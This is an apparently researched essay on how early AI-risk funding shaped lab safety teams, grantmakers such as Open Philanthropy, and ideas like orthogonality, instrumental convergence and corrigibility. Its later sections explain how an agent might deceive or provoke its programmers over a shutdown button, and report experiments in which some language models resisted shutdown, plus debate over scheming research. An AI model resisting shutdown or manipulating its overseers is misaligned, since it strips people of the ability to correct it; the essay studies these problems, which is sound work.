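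Early recruiters can take some credit when people continue their safety research at a new employer after the old one stops supporting it. They have much less influence over what companies do with the research. Leike was a senior employee who had been explicitly promised resources, and by his own account that wasn't enough.

When Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019, he also brought an argument for building more powerful systems. Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo from OpenAI arguing that language alone might be enough to produce general intelligence and that larger language models were worth building. GPT-3's release the next year led DeepMind to put more resources into that approach.

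### Who left, and where the teams stand in 2026

OpenAI has lost its senior safety staff at least twice. Christiano left in 2021, around the same time as the Anthropic group. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, while Leike joined Anthropic. Later that year OpenAI also disbanded the group that advised on its readiness for general AI. Miles Brundage, who led the group, had come to OpenAI from FHI and was the first author of the report on malicious uses.

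Some of these people left to do safety work elsewhere, so the field kept them. But with each departure, OpenAI lost someone who understood its models and could object from the inside. Christiano is now back in a different role, on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Google DeepMind has had more continuity, with a founder in charge of technical safety. In June 2026 it announced a plan to protect itself from its own AI agents if they go rogue, Fortune reported. With the plan, the company is treating a risk that worried attendees of the Singularity Summit in 2010 as a matter of company security. Fortune also reported that month that departures from Google DeepMind had raised doubts about whether its parent company could stay at the forefront of AI. The departures were among researchers in general and are not evidence that the safety team is shrinking.

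Anthropic made its promises in writing, so its actions are easier to compare with them. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards.

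Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company no longer promises to pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company may reasonably think that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone worse, but the people most worried about AI had valued the pledge because it was meant to hold under competitive pressure.

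Staff and critics disagree about what such changes mean. One employee who joined in 2021 has written publicly that he set down conditions under which he would resign, including a serious or wilful breach of the scaling policy. He wrote that he still thinks the company is an exceptionally good way to make AI go well. A critic replied by asking what would count as a breach if the policy's 2026 rewrite did not.

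The trust has had a similar reception. Critics see no independent safety expert among the directors it has helped to choose, who include the technology founders Reed Hastings of Netflix and Jay Kreps. Defenders answer that the trustees have the legal power to elect a majority of the board and were right to take their time over appointments. Some critics accept that this power is real but suspect that Anthropic's executives have a good deal of influence over how the trustees use it.

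### Did the same contacts speed up AI?

Any credit the early community gets for these safety teams should be weighed against what it did for the companies themselves. The same network introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor, popularised the worry that Musk and Altman gave as a reason for starting OpenAI, and helped fund Anthropic. If these companies brought dangerous systems closer, the harm could outweigh anything their safety teams have achieved.

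GPT-3 is the best evidence for this. Hao reports that Amodei argued for building it as fast as possible and holding back its release, so that OpenAI could use its lead to make the model safe. Colleagues who favoured a more gradual approach lost the argument. Amodei wanted to train the model on all ten thousand advanced chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

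In January 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published the "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Any competitor could now estimate how much a larger model would improve. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June, sooner than Amodei had wanted, and Hao describes how the release spurred researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies to ask for more resources.

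Human feedback later made the models commercially useful too. A raw language model continues whatever text it gets, but training on people's preferences makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Christiano has argued that developing the method did little harm, since the commercial benefits would have come soon anyway. But people who worried about AI risk did much of the work that turned a research model into something like ChatGPT.

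Anthropic added to the pressure even while it was holding Claude back. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. He concludes that once the public had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". In spring 2023, a month after Anthropic published *Core Views*, a leaked investor presentation showed that the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

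Any estimate of how much time all this saved is a guess. One critic of Anthropic thinks OpenAI alone brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but has no model to support that estimate. The early community is not solely to blame, because Radford, Sutskever, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wanted larger models, and none of them was a direct alumnus.

The case is weaker for Anthropic's early investors, because the company could probably have found other money. Wei Dai, a computer scientist long active in the online discussions around MIRI, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased AI risk, or become biased in its favour. These reasons had little to do with whether the company needed his money.

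### Would someone else have built it anyway?

Tallinn calls the criticism fair but gives three replies. First, well-known AI founders raise money easily, and he thinks Anthropic would have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. Second, his giving depends on his wealth, so a successful investment pays for more safety work. Third, that work is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would do well.

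Tallinn concedes that his name may have helped Anthropic recruit. He discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at about the time he made it, and he hesitated over whether it would signal approval. He has an obvious interest in saying that Anthropic did not need his money, but the company's other funding supports him. Schmidt also invested in the first round, and Anthropic later raised $8bn from Amazon alone.

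A single introduction could matter a great deal to DeepMind in 2010, because few investors were willing to fund it. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, according to a summary by Shortform (2026). By 2014, Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the company, and Facebook offered more than Google did. If Thiel had said no, the founders might have had to wait two or three years for others to take an interest, or they might have given up or taken other jobs.

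A broader reply is that someone would have built large language models anyway. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, and chips were getting cheaper each year. If the people most worried about AI had stayed away, less worried people would have built the frontier models, and on this view a somewhat later start would not have made up for that.

Google's behaviour suggests that a delay would have been possible. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then its head of AI research, urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them into it. Google had announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not put it on general release when ChatGPT came out. DeepMind underestimated scaling in about 2019 and fell behind. Meta's leaders weren't interested, and its researchers had to scrape together their own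 computing power. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have got a billion dollars for the technology without a clear idea of its use.

These reactions show that other companies were slow, but those companies might still have got there eventually. Google already had a chatbot, and researchers there and at Meta were asking for the resources to build larger models. Mallaby leans toward thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* disagrees, pointing out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have cooperated on nuclear weapons, and that Musk and Altman seem to have started the race for reasons unrelated to China.

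Christiano has defended the early scaling on other grounds. If companies delay scaling while chips keep improving, somebody can later use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI may advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. He thinks this effect, which people at OpenAI called "hardware overhang", was real, and he guesses that avoiding it did more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics answer that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so early scaling may have reduced one overhang but created another. Nvidia did expand production as demand grew, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

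If the AI companies would have arisen anyway, then Yudkowsky's introduction and Tallinn's investment deserve little blame for them, but also little credit for the safety teams inside them. The return on early spending then depends on whether people such as Christiano made those teams better than the ones the companies would have set up without them. Commercial pressure produces some safety work without help from the early AI risk community. Microsoft, for example, reined in its Bing chatbot in 2023 after its strange and hostile replies alarmed the public. But a company may have no commercial reason to check whether a model is behaving well in order to hide its goals, because such a model doesn't drive customers away immediately, as a hostile chatbot does.

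## How did it produce grantmakers?

A safety researcher at an AI company can work only on what the company will support. Outside the companies, grantmakers mostly decide which safety research gets support. Several people who have decided which AI safety projects get charitable money first worked for MIRI or FHI, and others learned about AI risk from people who had worked there.

One grantmaker can matter more than one researcher because grantmakers direct large sums. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has 11 staff on its capacity-building team, a third of its AI grantmakers. The team gave away more than $150m in 2025. That is about $13.6m per staff member, slightly more than the early community spent in sixteen years.

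Suppose one of these grantmakers chooses grants that do 10% more good than those chosen by whoever would otherwise have had the job. The gain is worth $1.36m a year, enough to pay four or five company researchers at Farquhar's rate of $300,000. A 2.2% improvement would be enough to pay one. But a grantmaker who is 10% worse than the alternative loses as much, and nobody can measure the value of grants to within a few per cent, so an organisation could employ the wrong person for years without finding out.

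A few people influence both how much money goes to a cause and who receives it. Their effect could be as large as that of the whole budget, minus the good the money would have done elsewhere. For AI risk, the two clearest examples are Jaan Tallinn, who had his own fortune, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and helped direct Dustin Moskovitz's.

### From research to grants

MIRI can claim a good deal of credit for Tallinn's concern about AI risk. In a phone call that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn said MIRI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He admitted he knew little about its research and thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease.

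Tallinn is now the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019. By one count of its public records, its grants for AI safety total about $53m, including $30m in 2023. That is four times what the early community spent in total, and it came from one donor whom MIRI had persuaded.

Daniel Dewey was a MIRI research associate before FHI hired him. In 2015 Open Philanthropy contracted him to survey the whole field of AI safety. Two years later, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017), he spoke as the programme officer in charge of its work on AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser also joined Open Philanthropy after leaving MIRI in 2015.

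Nick Beckstead argued with Karnofsky years before they became colleagues. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that he did not consider MIRI a strong choice for donors. In the comments, he worried about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone talks you into paying for a tiny chance of a huge benefit. Beckstead replied that nobody calls voting a mugging, even though a single vote in a swing state has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election.

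Karnofsky answered that small probabilities didn't bother him if he trusted them, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no idea how likely MIRI was to succeed, beyond a feeling that it was very unlikely. Beckstead later worked at FHI, then joined Open Philanthropy, and by 2016 he and Karnofsky were housemates.

Carl Shulman influenced grantmaking through argument. He and Michael Vassar were among the people who told Holden Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007, the year Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell. Karnofsky later said Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him because Shulman read the research behind his own views as critically as GiveWell would have.

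A second generation of entrants has since joined them. Asya Bergal, who had interviewed Christiano for AI Impacts, came to Open Philanthropy in 2021 and split her time between technical research grants and capacity-building. She moved to capacity-building full-time because she thought that team was having several times as much impact, though she now sees much better opportunities in technical research than she did then.

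### Karnofsky's case against MIRI

Karnofsky was a sceptic for most of the early period. On the 2011 call he told Tallinn that MIRI's work seemed like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Dario Amodei, also on the call, had similar doubts. He thought the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. Amodei therefore knew the community's arguments at least four years before OpenAI existed, but they had not convinced him at that point.

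The following year, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell did not recommend MIRI. He began with MIRI's hope of proving an AI design safe before anyone switched it on. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked such a proof, he thought the chance of disaster would be above 90%. Cryptographers have decades of practice, yet they often find that a "provably secure" system has a faulty proof or that the proof used the wrong definition of security. He thought it would be reckless to release an all-powerful AI based on an untested theory.

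He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Any program that works out which action would best achieve a goal could likewise report the action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky called a program that only reports a "tool" and one that acts an "agent". A highly intelligent tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, and might make all of MIRI's earlier theory unnecessary. To him, MIRI seemed to have assumed without argument that advanced AI would be an agent.

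His remaining objection was that the theory depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. He expected specialised systems to improve steadily and change the world first. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation:

- He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but saw no achievements to support the staff's belief that they were unusually rational.
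- MIRI's best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific claims. From their talks at the Summit he suspected that they disagreed with them.
- He considered the 2009 theft a major failure of hiring or of financial controls.
- Staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books instead of on AI or the theory of making it safe.

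He considered existential risk a fairly promising cause, but he advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts to charity, and wait for something better.

### MIRI's reply

Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past competence. He conceded that MIRI had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Karnofsky saw the time staff had spent building a movement as a lack of focus, but Muehlhauser defended it as a necessary first stage. He said a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough talented people who cared about the problem, and MIRI had had neither until very recently.

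Muehlhauser cited the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the Singularity Summit as evidence of success. Karnofsky replied that he had enjoyed all three but that they weren't enough. He argued that donors need more confidence in an organisation's staff when it broadly aims to reduce AI risk by building a community, because its success is much harder to check than that of an organisation with a narrow task.

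Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying that Google Maps works on a simple problem with a known map. A program that planned a cure for a disease would have to decide which of countless plans to consider, predict how people would react and explain the result. The full explanation might be impossible for anyone to follow, just as the chess computer Deep Blue's reason for a move is a search through billions of positions. If its programmers told it to prefer plans that people found convincing, it might produce convincing plans that were bad for those people. Making a tool safe would therefore take much the same expertise as making an agent safe. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

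MIRI had the stronger argument about tools, and Karnofsky later gave up much of his position. He was largely right about MIRI's problems as an organisation, some of which it had already begun to address, and he came to think it had improved a great deal since 2012.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky and MIRI kept talking. In October 2013 he asked MIRI's staff about their strategy and who was doing what, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2013). The following January he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that he was interested in global catastrophic risks generally and did not sharply distinguish those that could end humanity from the rest (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

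Two and a half years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate, and that this was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. He explains in more detail in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had been puzzled most by how few people with relevant expertise agreed with MIRI. In 2012 he assumed that any topic this important must have its experts, and that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to write down. His best guess was that these concerned tools and agents.

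He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. From what they told him, their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risk or were afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Open Philanthropy started a brief investigation in January 2014.

The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell agreed that getting AI systems to share human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their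 colleagues, so those colleagues could not have refuted them years before.

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

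Karnofsky then worried that he had noticed the cause too late. Elon Musk had given $10m to FLI, and the same events might have persuaded others. During 2015, Open Philanthropy helped fund FLI's research grants and hired Dewey for his survey, and Karnofsky changed his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. In early 2016, his *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that AI risk would be a major priority. Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on it that year than on its other causes, though not necessarily in money.

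### Was it the argument or the progress in AI?

Karnofsky calls his new view of the experts the most important change. The two events that did most to bring it about, the publication of *Superintelligence* and the conference, both came out of the early community. Bostrom wrote the book while employed by FHI, and Tallinn co-founded FLI, which organised the conference.

Progress in AI comes second in his account. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. They also made it look very hard to tell how a system reached its decisions. Both points undermined his 2012 argument.

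This order may give too little weight to the technology. Karnofsky had known the basic argument since 2007, and the book mainly presented it better. He was surprised by how well people received the book. Its readers in 2014 had just watched Google, Facebook and Musk compete to buy DeepMind, and the same book might have had little success in 2007.

But AI progress alone would not explain why Open Philanthropy moved so early. Other philanthropists could see the same advances, and in 2016 Karnofsky was still surprised by how little attention the risk had received, much of it from people in effective altruism. Faster progress probably made the argument easier to believe, but Karnofsky also needed to hear it from someone. He had been hearing it for eight years from the effective altruism community, which he was coming to respect for other reasons too. GiveWell had gained donors and job applicants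 from the community, and he had found that its enthusiasm for other causes, such as farm animal welfare, held up when Open Philanthropy investigated them.

Karnofsky's friendships may also have mattered. He told Open Philanthropy's readers that his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor, though he acknowledged that some of his exposure to the community's views had come through Beckstead. But people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. He cites none of MIRI's research results among his reasons for changing his mind about AI risk, and a book and a conference did more than any theorem to win over the field's largest funder.

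### How much money followed

By about the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy had given some $336m to AI safety, roughly 12% of all its grants and about 26 times what the early community had spent. The capacity-building team's $150m in 2025 was more than eleven times the early community's spending, although the team also works on other catastrophic risks.

Grants are a cost, so these ratios don't measure the return on the early money. They would be the same if all the later projects had failed. Moskovitz would presumably have given much of the money to other causes, so any good it did for AI safety has to be weighed against what those causes lost.

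Early donors can't take credit for all of Open Philanthropy's grants either. If progress in AI would have persuaded Karnofsky two years later even without MIRI and FHI, the early spending gained the field two extra years of his support. Those years could still be valuable, because the field had few other large donors in 2016, but they would account for only part of the $336m.

### A network that judges its own work

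The careers that brought knowledgeable people into grantmaking also meant that funders and applicants often knew one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this has become a weakness. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training of new safety researchers and for many of the organisations that later employ them. METR, which grew out of Christiano's research centre, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations in the same network. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

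The article's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts honestly. The greater danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out how a neural network produces its answers) "misguided", and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. University language researchers complain that newcomers to this work sometimes reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences.

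Some researchers have made a similar criticism of studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals. They compare these studies to research 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

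Grantmakers face the same difficulty when they assess themselves. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team surveyed 329 people about what had shaped their careers, and 60% named something the team was funding among their four main influences. The team chose whom to ask, and the respondents included staff at well-known organisations in its field. Bergal quotes one supporter of the team's work who received one of its career grants and then became a grantmaker. The survey is useful evidence that the programmes reached people, but weak evidence that those people did good work.

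Defenders of the network can reply that for years hardly anyone else was qualified or willing to judge this work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". American federal agencies still have little interest in funding alignment research. Academic review also has serious faults. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and overworked reviewers increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT.

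This was a strong reply in 2015, when Karnofsky could find no field with the right expertise, but it has weakened as universities have taken up the subject. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and a Harvard researcher describes AI safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students. Some of the remaining distance between safety researchers and academia is also by choice. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual conferences, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

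In 2012 Karnofsky treated the lack of expert support as a warning, and in 2016 he resolved to give it less weight. This change helped him fund a neglected problem early, but it also removed a safeguard, since a funder who takes this view could more easily persist with a mistake that outsiders had noticed.

Some outside checks exist. Open Philanthropy asked academics to review MIRI's research in 2016, before making its larger grants. Transformer's article is criticism from a grantee, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

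Money independent of Open Philanthropy has come more slowly than one might expect from the number of funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The US National Science Foundation announced $20m for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5m of that came from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 a new donor gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665m, more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2024, but FLI itself had grown out of the early community.

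The FTX Future Fund gave about $32m to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. It closed that November when the cryptocurrency company behind it went bankrupt, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. The British government has been a more independent source of support. In April 2023 it announced £100m for a new taskforce on advanced AI that would work partly on the risks. That October an association of AI companies promised $10m for safety research, and in December OpenAI offered another $10m. However, researchers who take money from AI companies may find it harder to criticise them.

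## What did the same spending achieve in ideas and technical results?

People in the early AI risk community stated most of their best-known ideas in ordinary English between 2001 and 2012. Most of the technical results came after 2013, when MIRI turned to mathematics. MIRI spent $3.3m between then and the end of 2015, about a quarter of the central estimate for all early spending, and some of that went on workshops and administration. The ideas have lasted better than the technical results, since researchers who test language models in 2026 still use the ideas but rarely need the theorems.

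### Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and value learning

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom named and argued for it in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". Yudkowsky had come to a similar view about ten years earlier, after first holding the opposite one. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed it would also be more moral than humans. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI shifted its focus to alignment around 2003. Without that change of mind, early donors might have kept paying to speed up AI.

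The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't show that companies are likely to build a machine with harmful goals, and a system that learns from human writing might pick up human values. The critic Clara Collier made this point in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which commenters debated under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A MIRI employee replied there that the danger depends on how powerful a system is and how precisely its makers can fix its goals, whatever the technology. On this view, deep learning makes things worse because nobody designs the goals directly. Another commenter answered that predictions about future machines must be based on how actual AI works. The thesis can't settle this disagreement, which is about what training does in practice.

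Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same things. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems would have reason to acquire more computers, avoid being switched off, and stop people from changing its goal, because each would let it prove more theorems. Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008. Yudkowsky made a related one the same year in the book that accompanied FHI's conference on catastrophic risks, and Bostrom named the idea in 2012. Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit but was not a MIRI employee, so early spending was only partly responsible for this work.

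In value learning, designers build a machine to work out its goals from evidence about people, rather than writing the goals down themselves. Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version in 2004, in which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Daniel Dewey, then a MIRI research associate, gave a mathematical version in 2011. His agent considers many possible utility functions, each of which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. It estimates how likely each function is to be the right one, then chooses the action with the best average score, weighted by those probabilities.

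Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a machine unsure what its owner wants may have a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or minus 10 to its owner, and the owner knows which. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, and so is giving up. If the machine lets the owner decide, the result is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone.

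This only works if the machine is already trying to serve its owner, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that programming errors can also remove the incentive to obey. For example, if the machine's list of things its owner might want leaves out any that would make its plan harmful, it will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

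MIRI did a good deal to make other people aware of these problems. Explaining its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy said the institute had played an important role in publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing by MIRI from 2001, when it believed very few others were paying attention, though it did not think MIRI had been the first to discuss the risks of AI.

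### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned part of instrumental convergence into a mathematical problem. Three of the authors worked at MIRI, which supported the research, and the fourth was Armstrong at FHI, so it is clearly a product of early spending. They called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and studied the simple case of a machine with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function with five properties:

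- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
- It builds successors and helper systems only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the agent points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. To see the difficulty, suppose the work is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by tricking them into leaving the button alone, or raise it to 90% by provoking them into pressing it. Either trick takes 1 point off the value of its work. If the agent shuts down, it gets only the shutdown points.

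| Points for shutting down | Average score: no trick | Average score: discourage pressing | Average score: provoke pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets no points for shutting down, it does best by deceiving its programmers so that they leave it on. If it gets 20 points, it does best by getting them to turn it off, and it might do something harmful on purpose to alarm them. It avoids manipulating them only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25 points. That range narrows as the agent loses fewer points by manipulating, and if it loses none, only a reward of exactly 10 works.

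A fixed reward won't stay in balance, because the value of the agent's work changes. If the agent wins a lottery, for instance, it has more to lose by shutting down. Armstrong had proposed a remedy called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button. In the paper's version, the adjustment after an action *a* is:

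adjustment(*a*) = expected value of normal work if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody presses

Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this adjustment shuts down when told to and won't make even a tiny sacrifice just to change the chance of someone pressing the button. But they also found two serious flaws.

They illustrate one of these with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so if it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score when nobody presses it is 10. The adjustment gives the agent the same score when the arm presses the button, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent like this would arrange for its own shutdown after any bad luck, as if that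 stopped the bad luck from happening. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after a disappointment, so that people would press it.

The agent also doesn't care whether the machines it builds can be shut down. In one hypothetical example, it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop on command would take a little effort, and the agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to its normal work to do this, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it would have lost if the machinery couldn't be shut down.

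The paper therefore acknowledged that its problem remained unsolved. It also left open what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through a construction project, where stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby. The paper suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation, but said it was unclear what could replace it.

### Successors, cooperation and unproved mathematics

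MIRI also wanted to know how an AI system that redesigns itself could be confident that its successor was safe. One approach is for the system to approve any successor that acts only when it can prove the action is safe. To justify this, the system must establish that whatever its successor proves is true. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only when it can prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore can't establish that everything it might prove is true. It can do this for a successor with weaker assumptions, but each generation can then prove less than the last.

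Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar partly got around this in 2015. They programmed a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. They had to assume that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, and they needed more such assumptions for systems that replace themselves repeatedly. They did not show how to trust a successor that reasons in ways its predecessor can't follow, or one that, like today's language models, doesn't work by proof.

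Löb's theorem was more helpful in MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other. In 2014 Christiano, Yudkowsky and four colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise betrays it. Two such programs will cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this if-then statement, and by Löb's theorem they can then prove that both cooperate.

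This assumes that the programs have unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limited resources, as MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports. Nobody at MIRI found a satisfactory general answer to the more basic question of how an agent that knows its own code should reason about what would happen if it did something the code rules out.

Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016 after several years of work, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real reasoner doesn't know a distant digit of pi until it calculates it, but it can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues defined good reasoning under this uncertainty using an imaginary market, where the price of each mathematical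 statement is the probability the reasoner gives it. The reasoning counts as good if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

The team proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. They also proved that the prices eventually become consistent with one another and that they reflect many patterns long before anyone proves the statements involved. But the algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

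### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Experiments on language models mostly use the concept of instrumental convergence without MIRI's mathematics. For example, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of questions to answer. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next question would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The researchers concluded that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, and that the behavior may be hard to eliminate.

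The experiment relied only on the idea from *Corrigibility* that an agent might avoid shutdown to complete its work. It didn't require anyone to write down a language model's utility function or calculate an adjustment to it. A model may also have learned to put finishing a task above other instructions, without reasoning about its own survival.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will do so when their actions would lead to catastrophe. It argues that most of the results for twelve of the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also argues that resisting shutdown may not always be undesirable. The early community's concept gave researchers something to look for, but their findings so far don't establish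 the stronger claim. Work on the problem continues with *ShutdownMod* (2026), a new shutdown evaluation that cites the 2015 paper alongside the recent experiments.

A smaller group of theorists still works directly on the 2015 problem:

- *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts later changes. It claims to satisfy four of the five requirements, and to satisfy the fifth, about successors, with an extension.
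- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates all five and notes that utility indifference fails to ensure honesty or to make successors safe. It separates safety goals from ordinary performance and proves that the safety goals take priority even when the system makes approximation errors.
- *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), a philosophy paper, considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It has to answer the 2015 objection that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button, and it argues that it can.

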